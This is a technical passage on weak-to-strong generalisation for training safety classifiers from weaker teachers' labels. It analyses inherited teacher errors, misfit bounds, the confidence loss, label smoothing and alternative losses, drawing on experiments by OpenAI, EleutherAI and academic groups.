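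The team also tracked how often student and teacher agreed during training, and the results differed across the three label sets it discusses in detail. Students trained on the weak model's labels often overfitted to their teacher, as in the main experiments, and the confidence loss reduced this. Students overfitted much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts. Those errors follow a rule based on one easily detected feature (answer correctly, but reverse the answer if the prompt is long), and a language model can learn it early. Students trained on labels with random flips often kept improving throughout training, because they learned what the correct labels had in common and the wrong ones followed no rule they could learn.

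These differences affect when to stop training. Training for longer does little harm when the teacher's errors are scattered, but if the errors depend on prompt length, the developer may have to stop before the student has learned the task.

The last two sets in the table resemble the patterns that Oyen and colleagues compared. Flipping the labels of items on which the ceiling model has low confidence moves the boundary between the classes only a little, because those items lie near it. Oyen and colleagues found flips most damaging far from the boundary, where the high-confidence items lie. A student would probably not fit these flipped labels at first, because they contradict its most confident predictions. But if the high-confidence items share a recognisable feature, such as an obvious insult, the student could learn to reverse the label whenever that feature appears.

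Building the five artificial sets requires the correct labels, and a real teacher is unlikely to err on exactly the longest prompts. Burns and colleagues point out that random noise does not represent human mistakes well. The experiment shows how widely results can differ at the same error rate, but a developer would still have to find out where the results from a particular teacher's labels fall within that range.

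### When copying the teacher is trivial

Burns and colleagues tested both plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss with the teacher's label in the prompt. Each prompt ended with the label, stated as an opinion, and then a question about what the model thought.

| Average PGR | Plain fine-tuning | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
| Teacher's label in the prompt | 0.002 | 0.046 |

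The confidence loss did slightly better than plain fine-tuning, but its average has an uncertainty of ±0.108, so it isn't clearly above zero. On several tasks, students trained with the confidence loss did generalise beyond the labels they were trained on. The loss probably did poorly on the other tasks because reinforcing a student's own predictions helps little once those predictions copy the teacher's.

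The students had the same pretrained knowledge as before, and the teacher's labels were no less accurate. The only change was how easily the students could copy the labels. A student that knows the right answer can therefore still learn the wrong one if the training data makes that an easier way to reach a low loss.

### Choosing a teacher for a safety classifier

Suppose a developer can choose between two teachers. One is 80% accurate, with random errors that are equally common in both classes. The other is 90% accurate and mislabels every request of one recognisable kind, but no others. Given enough data and no prior knowledge, a student of the first teacher would approach the highest accuracy it is capable of, while a student of the second would stay at 90%. In harm detection, the second student's errors would also be easier to exploit, because anyone who discovered the pattern could phrase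 harmful requests to fit it.

Real teachers fall between these extremes, and their accuracy is still an incomplete guide to how well the student will do. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on which of the teacher's errors the student can represent. In experiments with 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that students gained less when their mistakes before training overlapped more with the teacher's. The correlation was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35, still statistically significant, when the gap in accuracy between the two models was held constant. This doesn't show that the overlap caused the smaller gains, but that explanation makes sense, because a student that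 already makes its teacher's mistakes is unlikely to depart from the wrong labels.

The same study compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The most capable teacher may therefore make many of the same mistakes as the student, and a slightly less accurate teacher from a different family may work better.

A developer needs some correct labels to find out what kind of errors a teacher makes. The developer can compare the teacher's labels with human labels separately for each topic, language, length and style of request, looking first for groups in which the teacher is wrong more than half the time. The developer can also train a small classifier to predict from the text alone whether the teacher's label is wrong. If the classifier beats chance on new examples, the errors have a pattern that the student could also learn. If it doesn't, that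 is weaker evidence that the errors have no pattern, because a large student may find patterns that a small classifier misses.

Either check takes more data than measuring accuracy. If 1% of traffic is harmful and the teacher misses a tenth of the harmful items, a random sample of 10,000 items contains about ten misses. Ten misses are enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate, but far too few to reveal that most of the misses involve, say, financial jargon.

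## Which teacher errors a linear student inherits

If a student is linear, we can calculate exactly which of its teacher's errors it inherits. A linear student's output is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the internal activations of a pretrained model, and training adjusts only the weights. Developers build classifiers this way because training one small layer on top of a frozen model takes little compute. The calculation also explains why the students in the SciQ test, which could use everything their teachers used, barely improved on them.

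### The inherited-error identity

Let *f* be the correct output for each input, for example +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. The teacher outputs *f* + *e*, where *e* is its error. The teacher's mean squared error, written ‖*e*‖², is the average of *e*² over all inputs.

The student's features split any such function *e* into two parts. P*e* is the weighted sum of the features that best approximates *e*, and Q*e* is the remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with every feature (their product averages zero), because otherwise changing the weights would improve the approximation.

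A student trained by least squares on plenty of the teacher's labels ends up at the best approximation to *f* + *e*, which is P*f* + P*e*. It therefore misses the truth by P*e* − Q*f*. These two pieces are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add:

student's error = ‖Q*f*‖² + ‖P*e*‖²

The term ‖Q*f*‖² is the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. It would remain even with perfect labels, so it is the ceiling's error. The term ‖P*e*‖² is the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent, and the student inherits all of it. The teacher's own error is ‖P*e*‖² + ‖Q*e*‖², and subtracting one from the other gives

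gain over the teacher = ‖Q*e*‖² − ‖Q*f*‖²

A student has a lower error than its teacher if the error it filters out is larger than the part of the truth it cannot express. This explains the two cases from Li and Cai in which teachers with an error of 5 produced students with errors of 3 and 6. In both cases, the ceiling's error is 2, and the teacher's error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. The student that filters out the 4 and inherits the 1 has an error of 2 + 1 = 3. The student that filters out the 1 and inherits the 4 has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than its teacher's.

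A linear student also inherits the teacher's omissions. If the true label depends on a feature that the teacher doesn't use, the student won't use it either, even if it could have. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), an analysis of linear regression, describes this as a ceiling that a deficient teacher imposes on its student. Pretraining can help such a student only by giving it good features, and it can't supply information missing from the labels.

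When a small guard model is trained on a much better model's labels, the teacher's error *e* is small, and most of the student's error is ‖Q*f*‖², the part due to its limited features. The student then does worse than its teacher, and better features would help it more than better labels.

### Two teachers with the same error

In a simple example, each prompt has three independent features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true label is *u*, which records whether the prompt is harmful. The feature *z* records whether it is long, and *v* records some formatting detail. The student has access to *u* and *z* but not to *v*.

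| | Teacher outputs *u* + *z* + 2*v* | Teacher outputs *u* + 2*z* + *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's mean squared error | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Student's output | *u* + *z* | *u* + 2*z* |
| Student's mean squared error | 1 | 4 |
| PGR, by squared error | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy of the teacher's verdicts | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy of the student's verdicts | 75% | 50% |

Among prompts with the same *u* and *z*, *v* is positive as often as negative, so its effect on the labels averages out and the student doesn't learn to use *v*. The errors due to *z* remain, and the student learns them as if they were part of the task.

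The last two rows convert each output into a verdict: harmful if it is positive, harmless if it is negative, and chosen at random if it is zero. The student of the teacher that relies heavily on prompt length then does no better than chance, even though the student's squared error is lower than the teacher's. Its PGR for accuracy is −0.33. The identity is exact only for squared error, and lower squared error doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

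### Disagreement as an estimate of the gain

A developer can measure the gain without any correct labels if the student can represent the truth exactly, so that Q*f* is zero. After training, the teacher's output minus the student's is then Q*e*, and the gain equals the mean squared difference between the two outputs.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version. They call the disagreement between student and teacher "misfit" and show that the gain is at least as large as the misfit whenever the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two of them is also in the set. The trained student is the point in the set nearest to the teacher, and the truth is also in the set, so the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees.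 Much as in Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth. If the student can only come close to the truth, or has limited data, the result still holds, apart from error terms that shrink as the features improve and the data grows.

In their experiments, the gain matched the misfit closely. One set of tests used real molecular data to predict properties such as solubility. The student was a linear layer on a 12-layer model pretrained for 100 epochs, and the teachers used 2-layer models pretrained for two epochs. The result suggests choosing, from several trained students, the one for which the teacher's error minus the misfit is smallest. On one dataset this rule correctly picked the best of eight students, though it ranked some of the others in the wrong order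 and every student's actual error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than this difference. The rule is also less useful in practice because measuring the teacher's error requires correct labels, and a developer who has those can score the students directly.

When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model with the better features became the teacher, the student's disagreement with its teacher (the misfit) matched the accuracy it lost. Model size did not determine which model should be the student. With very little pretraining data, a 2-layer network learned better features than an 8-layer one, and the larger network was the worse student.

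Guard models usually train on cross-entropy, not squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to cross-entropy for convex sets of models. They also analysed blends of *k* networks, because most real networks don't form convex sets. For these blends, the result holds with an error that approaches zero as *k* grows.

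### Classification and neighbouring examples

Lang and colleagues reach similar conclusions about classification by a different method. They define which inputs count as neighbours, for example two texts that paraphrase each other, and build their theory on these pairs. The theory also allows the teacher to skip inputs, as a keyword rule does when no keyword occurs.

Of the harmful prompts that the teacher labelled, suppose it got a share α wrong. The key condition on these prompts is expansion. An expansion of *c* means that if a sufficiently large group makes up some share of the correctly labelled prompts, its neighbours must include more than *c* times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. If *c* is 0.8, for instance, the neighbours of a group containing half of the correctly labelled prompts must include more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The condition only has to hold for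 groups that a student of the given type could classify correctly.

Now suppose that the student gives neighbours the same verdict. When it learns to classify a group of correctly labelled prompts, it also gets their wrongly labelled neighbours right, whatever the teacher's labels for them. To copy the teacher's mistakes, it would have to misclassify many prompts that the teacher got right, which would raise its training loss. If *d* is the share of the teacher's labels with which the student disagrees, the bound is

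student's error ≤ *d* + α(1 − 1.5*c*)

If the teacher's error α is 20% and *c* = 1, a student that disagrees with *d* = 20% of the labels has an error of at most 10%, half the teacher's. Without expansion, we could conclude only that the student's error is at most *d* + α, or 40%.

The same reasoning covers prompts that the teacher skipped. If the student misclassified many of them, it would also misclassify their correctly labelled neighbours, and this would show up as disagreement with the teacher. Here the theory requires the skipped prompts to have enough neighbours of both kinds, correctly and wrongly labelled. The bound on the student's error is then

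(*d* − *c*α) / (*c*(1 − 2α))

or the size of the groups too small for the expansion condition, if that is larger. With the same α and *c*, a student that disagrees with 26% of the labels has an error of at most 10% on prompts for which it never received a label.

Both bounds assume that the teacher is right about more than half of the prompts it labels in each class and that the student fits the labels reasonably well. As written here, they also assume that the student always gives neighbouring inputs the same verdict. Exceptions add to the bound, and under a stricter form of expansion the student only has to give most inputs the same verdict as most of their neighbours.

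Whether the bounds help with a teacher's blind spot depends on which examples count as neighbours. Suppose the teacher mislabels every harmful request written in trading jargon. If the neighbours of those requests are all in jargon too, no correctly labelled example can correct the errors. The student can correct them only if it treats a jargon request and its plain-language paraphrase as the same request.

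Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible" and negative if it occurred less often. It skipped reviews where the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on a pretrained model's text embeddings. The researchers generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4.

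| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error on the reviews it labelled | 11% | 33% |
| Bound on the student's error there | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error there, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on skipped reviews, worst of five runs | 16% | 29% |

The bound correctly indicated that the student would improve on the teacher for negative reviews and might not for positive ones. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one dataset, and the expansion figures come from a heuristic search because an exact calculation is intractable. The teacher's uneven error rates could also explain the result, since it mislabels 33% of positive reviews and 11% of negative ones. If those errors were random within each class, the student would label a review positive only when its probability of being positive was above about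 0.70. That threshold alone would raise accuracy on negative reviews and lower it on positive ones.

### The most accurate teacher may not be the best one

A developer training the student with access to *u* and *z* could choose between a teacher that outputs *u* + 3*v*, with an error of 9, and one that outputs *u* + *z*, with an error of 1. The student learns *u* exactly from the first teacher, even though that teacher has the larger error, but inherits the second teacher's error of 1.

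Weighting the teachers by accuracy doesn't solve the problem. The blend with the lowest error gives *u* + 3*v* a weight of 0.1 and *u* + *z* a weight of 0.9, and a student trained on it has an error of 0.81. A student trained only on the less accurate teacher, *u* + 3*v*, would have zero error. Li and Cai prove that accuracy-based weights can be worse than the best weights by an arbitrarily large factor, counting only the error above the ceiling's. That factor can grow without limit while the absolute loss stays small, so it overstates the damage.

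Averaging several teachers can also reduce their error without improving the student. Two teachers that output *u* + *z* + *v* and *u* + *z* − *v* each have an error of 2, and their average has an error of 1. But averaging removes only *v*, which the student would have filtered out anyway. A developer who pools labels from several large models benefits from adding a model with different learnable errors, but a rise in the pool's accuracy doesn't show that a new model has them.

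In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teacher's errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai did not test real teachers, and it is unclear how often this difference matters in practice.

### Two worlds that look the same without correct labels

Li and Cai show with a small example that developers cannot, in general, identify the best teacher by training students on every teacher and comparing the results on unlabelled data. The student again has access to *u* and *z* only. One teacher outputs 2*u* + *z* + *v* and the other −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The truth is ½*u* + *v* in one world and its negative, −½*u* − *v*, in the other.

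| Mean squared error | Truth is ½*u* + *v* | Truth is −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 2*u* + *z* + *v* | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student, 2*u* + *z* | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher −2*u* + *z* − *v* | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student, −2*u* + *z* | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight for 2*u* + *z* + *v* in a blend | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical in both worlds, and so is every comparison among them, but the right decision is different in each. If the truth is ½*u* + *v*, the developer should use the teacher 2*u* + *z* + *v* directly, because a student trained on it does worse. In the other world, the student is the better choice. Any procedure without correct labels, however much unlabelled data it has, will therefore get this decision wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

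Misfit also fails to determine the gain here. The student 2*u* + *z* differs from its teacher by *v* in both worlds, so the misfit is 1 in both, but the gain is −1 in one and 3 in the other. This happens because the student cannot represent the *v* in the truth. If the developer knew that the student could represent the truth, the misfit would give the gain exactly, but the developer still wouldn't know the best blend of teachers. Agreement among the teachers is no substitute, because their disagreements don't reveal an error they all share.

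### What a few clean labels add

Although unlabelled data can't settle the choice, very little is missing. Let *q* be the teacher's output minus its student's. Li and Cai show that

gain = ‖*q*‖² − 2 × (average of *f* × *q*)

The developer can measure ‖*q*‖² on unlabelled data and estimate the remaining term, a single average, from a sample of correct labels. For the teacher 2*u* + *z* + *v* in the two worlds above, *q* is *v*. The correct label times *v* is always positive (0.5 or 1.5) in one world and negative (−0.5 or −1.5) in the other, so the developer needs only one correct label to tell them apart.

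Real cases need more labels because the labels are noisy and the gain may be close to zero. The number needed grows with the variance of the noise and with the inverse square of the size of the gain, so a gain half as large requires about four times as many labels. It doesn't depend on how many features the student has. In Li and Cai's simulations, keeping the chance of misjudging the sign of any teacher's gain to 10% took 175 clean labels for two unrelated teachers and 749 for 256. When the teachers were duplicates, 100 to 110 labels were enough for any number of teachers.

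Choosing how to blend *m* teachers also takes few clean labels. With labels of +1 and −1, a blend chosen using *n* clean labels has an expected error at most (*m* − 1)/*n* above that of the best blend. For five teachers and 400 clean labels, that is 0.01. Training the student on clean labels alone takes many more, and the number grows with how many of the student's features the task involves. In theory, then, a clean set too small to teach the task can still be large enough to choose among models that have learned it from weak labels. This advantage disappears once clean labels are plentiful, and weak teachers with a large inherited error can then limit the student's accuracy.

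These results assume that the clean examples are a random sample, which would contain few or none of the rarer harms. Li and Cai confirm in their analysis of rare inputs that such gaps can account for most of the error. A developer who searches for rare harms instead of sampling at random would have to reweight the examples to estimate averages over ordinary traffic.

### Does similarity predict the gain in language models?

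The theory suggests that a student should learn more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* is the main empirical test of this, using the 12 model pairs and 15 tasks mentioned earlier. The pairs combined four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, all trained with OpenAI's confidence loss.

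The researchers measured similarity before training the students. Similarity here is how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with unrelated mistakes, will agree on 82% of them, so their similarity is zero. The measure also uses the models' probabilities, so outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 count as nearly the same.

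By the correlations given earlier, similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in the students' improvement, but for only about 12% of what is left after adjusting for the accuracy gap. Most of its predictive power therefore overlaps with the simpler fact that a student learns more from a teacher that starts well ahead of it. Similarity before training is also an indirect test of the linear theory, which depends on whether the student *can* represent an error, not whether it already makes that error.

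On average, the study's students began at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5%, with a PGR of about 0.46. The teachers averaged 79.2% and the ceiling models 86.3%. On examples that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the trained students were right 71.9% of the time, so they copied fewer than a third of these mistakes. They were right 42.2% of the time on examples that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong.

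The researchers attribute the 42.2% to knowledge passed from teacher to student, but two training runs of one model will also differ on borderline questions, so chance may account for part of the figure. In the linear theory with unlimited data, a student cannot have a lower error than its ceiling. With limited data, the ceiling is only an estimate. A model that was right wherever either the teacher or the ceiling model was right would have reached 89.2%.

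### Where the linear theory stops

The identity depends on a fixed limit on what the student can represent. Full fine-tuning doesn't impose one, because a large network can represent almost any set of labels. Q*e* would then be zero, and the identity would predict a student exactly as good as its teacher. OpenAI's fine-tuned students did better than their teachers, so something in the training must have limited what they learned. For example, in the networks studied in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, whether the student improves at all depends on when training stops.

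A linear student can outperform its teacher even when it fits every one of the teacher's training labels. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyse a student with more features than training examples, which fits all the weak labels exactly using the smallest possible weights. The teacher is barely more accurate than chance, and the student could represent it perfectly. With too few weak labels, the student also ends up guessing, but with enough of them its accuracy approaches 100%. Keeping the weights small makes the student rely more on the few features that vary most, which include the one that determines the truth. It also spreads the teacher's errors thinly over the many other features, where they hardly affect predictions on new inputs. The result relies on idealised, normally distributed features, but it shows that a student able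 to copy its teacher's errors need not learn them. The identity doesn't capture this because it assumes unlimited data.

Fine-tuning also changes the features. Awano and Suzuki (2026) account for this in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which studies two-layer networks trained as reward models. They prove that a student can learn the right feature for a task from weak labels if pretraining has already organised its knowledge suitably. Training on weak labels also preserved the student's other abilities in cases where standard fine-tuning erased them. Their experiments used synthetic data, and a two-layer network is much simpler than a guard model with billions of parameters.

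Li and Cai's results extend to fine-tuning only while the network behaves almost linearly, which means its weights barely move. Even tuning the stopping point separately for each teacher breaks their assumptions. A developer who fine-tunes a whole guard model therefore can't calculate in advance which errors it will inherit. The developer can still score the finished student and its teacher on the same clean labels, which requires no assumptions about how either model works.

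## The confidence loss and other regularisers on open models

A developer can change the training so that the student copies fewer of its teacher's errors. The best-known method is the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. It replaces part of each weak label with the student's current prediction. Earlier research on noisy labels offers several alternatives, and researchers have since tried many of these methods on open models.

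### How the confidence loss works

Let *q* be the weak label, meaning the teacher's probability of harm, and *p* the student's. Plain training pulls *p* towards *q*. The confidence loss pulls it towards a blend:

target = (1 − α) × *q* + α × *r*

Here *r* is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α is its weight. The loss is the usual cross-entropy between the target and *p*.

Suppose the teacher gives a prompt a 0.8 probability of harm and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.4. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.2, which is what the student already predicts, so the pull towards the teacher vanishes. (The pull of cross-entropy on the student's raw score, before conversion to a probability, equals the target minus the prediction. In this example it falls from 0.6 in plain training to 0.2 and then to 0.)

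If predictions are rounded at 0.5, a weak label can't reverse the student's classification by itself once α reaches 0.5, because the target stays on the same side of the threshold as the student's prediction. The student therefore has to learn the task from the weak labels early in training. Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With a maximum of 0.75, a weak label of 0.8 can reverse an opposing classification only in the first 10% of training. After that, the student's classification of an item can change only through what it learns from other items.

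### Why the median threshold fails when harm is rare

Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold at the median prediction in each batch rather than at one half, so that half of the predictions rounded up and half rounded down. This stops a student that leans towards one answer from reinforcing that tendency until it gives the same answer to everything. The adjustment made little difference for most datasets but a large difference for a few.

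The median suited their language tasks because the two classes were about equally common. If only 1% of prompts are harmful, almost three-quarters of 32-prompt batches contain none, yet the median rule still rounds 16 predictions in each batch up to "harmful". A harmless prompt with a weak label of 0.02 could then get a target of 0.755, and the student would learn to flag ordinary requests. Burns and colleagues found that confidence losses worked poorly on highly imbalanced data. They recommend estimating the share of each class from the teacher's predictions and setting the threshold to match.

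Even that is awkward for harm detection. One per cent of a batch of 32 is less than one prompt, so the developer would have to compute the threshold over thousands of recent predictions. The teacher's estimate may also be far off. A teacher with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 2.9% of this traffic, almost three times the true share. Balancing the training data beforehand, as OpenAI did, is simpler.

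### Results at OpenAI and EleutherAI

The rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, for OpenAI's smallest teacher and largest student, came mainly from the student copying fewer of the teacher's mistakes. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. In a handful of cases, the student's answers matched the true labels more often than they matched the teacher's labels it was trained on. The choice of when to stop training also mattered less.

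The confidence loss made the smaller students slightly worse, and it helped little or did harm when teacher and student were close in size. This makes sense because adding the student's prediction to the label improves it only if the student correctly classifies some examples that the teacher mislabels.

EleutherAI also tested the confidence loss in its replication, in which the student (Llama 3 8B) beat the teacher (Qwen1.5 0.5B) on all 21 datasets that had room for improvement. EleutherAI measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

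The confidence loss, with α at 0.5, did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI found only weak evidence of a typical benefit (p = .135 in a t-test and .079 in a Wilcoxon test). The evidence looks stronger if we only count wins, since the confidence loss would win on 16 or more datasets only about 1.3% of the time if the two losses were equally good. But EleutherAI's tests also account for the size of the differences, and their higher p-values suggest that the confidence loss did much worse on some of the other five datasets. A developer working at this scale should probably expect a small gain on most tasks and an occasional larger drop in performance.

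EleutherAI's result is consistent with OpenAI's. If compute grows with the square of parameter count, as EleutherAI assumes, its student used about 256 times as much compute as its teacher. In OpenAI's widest pairing, the student used ten million times as much. EleutherAI used a guess at GPT-4's size to estimate where its own pair would fall on OpenAI's chart, and found that the confidence loss had little effect at that point too.

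EleutherAI also tried other ways of relying more on the student, but none brought a consistent gain. An entropy loss blended in the student's unrounded prediction, which amounts to penalising uncertainty. A "confidence window" restricted training to examples on which the student was unsure. EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated this once. Relabelling limits the damage from overfitting, because a copy that imitates the first student perfectly does no worse than the first student. After many rounds, however, the labels might drift towards whatever pattern is easiest for the student to learn, even if it is unrelated to the task.

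In the remaining experiments, EleutherAI trained two probes, which are simple classifiers, on the student's middle-layer activations, with the weak labels as targets. One was a logistic regression, and the other took a vote among the 50 most similar examples. EleutherAI used the probes' predictions as final answers, as new training labels, or to remove the 10% of examples on which the probe and the weak label disagreed most. All three uses did worse than ordinary training overall, and much worse on some datasets.

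Burns and colleagues at OpenAI likewise saw no significant improvement from stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) or LoRA, which restricts how far fine-tuning can change each layer. They also rewarded the student for answering a question and its paraphrase in the same way, which Lang and colleagues' theory of neighbouring examples would favour, but saw no gain on the few datasets they tried. Training only on the teacher's most confident labels helped when the teacher was about 60% accurate, but not when it was 70 to 80% accurate. Burns and colleagues didn't fully tune these methods, so some might work with more effort.

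EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but that larger models may behave differently.

### Label smoothing

The confidence loss has an older and simpler relative. Label smoothing moves every label towards one half:

target = (1 − *s*) × *q* + *s*/2

With *s* at 0.2, smoothing changes a hard "harmful" label from 1 to 0.9. It uses the same formula as the confidence loss, but with one half in place of the student's rounded prediction. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation* (2017) treats smoothing as a special case of blending a noisy label with another model's prediction. The blend can be closer to the truth than the label if the label and the prediction have independent errors. For example, if both have the same mean squared error, and their errors are unrelated and average zero, their average has half that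 mean squared error. Smoothing lacks this benefit because one half carries no information about the prompt.

Researchers have disagreed about whether smoothing helps with wrong labels. As *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) recounts, Lukasik and colleagues argued in 2020 that it does, partly because it keeps the model's weights small. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, showed that the answer depends on the error rate. Random errors already smooth the labels: if 10% of labels flip, a flexible student learns to give even a certainly harmful prompt a probability of only 0.9. Let *s*₀ be the best amount of smoothing for correct labels and *e* the flip rate. The best amount for the noisy labels is then

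*s* = (*s*₀ − 2*e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

If *s*₀ is 0.2, the best smoothing value is about 0.11 when 5% of labels flip and 0 when 10% do. At 30% it is −1, which turns a "harmful" label into 1.5 and a "harmless" one into −0.5. Negative smoothing pushes the student to be more confident than the noisy labels alone would make it. Wei and colleagues found in practice that negative smoothing works much better after an initial period of ordinary training, because by then the student has mostly learned the correctly labelled examples.

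Smoothing has a more basic limitation for a guard model. It moves every target closer to one half but never past it, so with unlimited data it changes the student's confidence but not which items it flags. In the earlier example, where the teacher misses 35% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the student would still flag an item only when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 0.75. Smoothing can therefore improve accuracy only by reducing overfitting on limited data.

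*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that students performed worse when their teachers were trained on smoothed labels rather than hard ones, even when smoothing made the teachers more accurate.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Cross-entropy pulls hardest on the examples where the student most disagrees with the label. This is useful if the labels are correct, but it gives wrong labels the most influence over a student that knows better. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a loss that reduces this influence. If *v* is the probability that the student gives to the label, the loss is

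L = (1 − *v*^*k*) / *k*

As *k* approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At *k* = 1 it becomes 1 − *v*, which is much less sensitive to wrong labels but hard to train with. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a network trained with a loss of the *k* = 1 type reached 38% accuracy after 2,000 passes through clean data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 40% after seven passes. Zhang and Sabuncu chose *k* = 0.7.

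The new loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by *v*^*k*, where *v* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label. If the teacher marks a harmful prompt harmless and the student gives it a 0.99 probability of harm, *v* is 0.01. With *k* = 0.7, the wrong label's gradient is then 4% of what it would be under cross-entropy. A truncated version ignores an example while *v* is below a threshold, which Zhang and Sabuncu set at 0.5. With only two classes, that threshold would discard every label the student disagrees with.

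The results depended on the pattern of label errors. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with 40% of labels subject to random replacement, generalised cross-entropy raised accuracy from 81.9% with ordinary cross-entropy to 87.1%. When the errors instead swapped similar classes, such as cats and dogs, at a 40% rate, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 76.7%, although the truncated version of the loss reached 82.3%. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the network had become confident in the wrong labels, in which case the loss preserves the errors. Burns and colleagues tried generalised cross-entropy on weak labels and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. A weak model's mistakes are probably more like swaps between similar classes than random replacements.

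### Reverse cross-entropy

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, studied a loss that exchanges the roles of label and prediction:

L = −[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]

Ordinary cross-entropy is smallest when the student matches the teacher's probability, whereas reverse cross-entropy is smallest when the student is certain of whichever answer the teacher favours. With reverse cross-entropy, weak labels of 0.51 and 0.99 both push the student towards 1, but the push from 0.51 is much gentler. Reverse cross-entropy needs soft labels because it takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability, which is infinite when that probability is 0.

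Reverse cross-entropy should help when the teacher is unsure but its labels usually fall on the correct side of one half. Xu and colleagues tested this by shrinking the labels' distance from one half to as little as a thousandth of its original size. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy got much worse. The shrinking didn't switch any labels between harmful and harmless, so the test shows tolerance for uncertain labels but provides little evidence about wrong ones.

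They also give a theoretical reason to prefer confident students, which supports the confidence loss. They extend the earlier misfit results to models that don't form a convex set. Their bound on the student's error includes the entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, so a more certain student gets a better guarantee, all else being equal. But the bound has another term that depends on how far the student is from the truth, so certainty about wrong answers doesn't help.

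In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues fully fine-tuned open models from the GPT-2 and Qwen families on two sets of preference data. CAI-Harmless labels which reply is less harmful, and HH-RLHF labels which reply people preferred. They also proposed an adaptive loss, which applies reverse cross-entropy to the teacher's least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest. Symmetric loss, from earlier work, adds the two losses on every example. For the preference data, the table gives average accuracy over six pairs of models. For ImageNet, it gives accuracy for one pair, with AlexNet as the teacher and the larger DINO model as the student.

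| Loss | CAI-Harmless | HH-RLHF | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.23% | 67.36% | 66.68% |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.93% | 68.03% | 54.63% |
| Confidence loss | 95.15% | 67.96% | 68.06% |
| Adaptive loss | 95.54% | 68.38% | 70.03% |
| Symmetric loss | 95.31% | 68.65% | 68.42% |

Reverse cross-entropy is risky by itself. It lost to ordinary cross-entropy with every Qwen pair on CAI-Harmless and by 12 points on ImageNet. The combined losses did better, but on the harmlessness data the average gain was only about 0.1 to 0.3 points. Xu and colleagues report the best of four settings for the adaptive loss and the best of five for the symmetric loss, which biases the comparison with cross-entropy in favour of both.

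Even with the best of six settings, the confidence loss did no better than cross-entropy on CAI-Harmless. However, Xu and colleagues describe a version in which the weight on the teacher's label starts at zero and rises, the reverse of OpenAI's schedule. This may be a notation error, but if they trained the models that way, the comparison is unfair to the confidence loss.

### When a penalty on large weights can help

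Theoretical work suggests why standard regularisers so often fail. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The teacher learns from noisy measurements of the true values, and the student then learns from the teacher's labels on new inputs.

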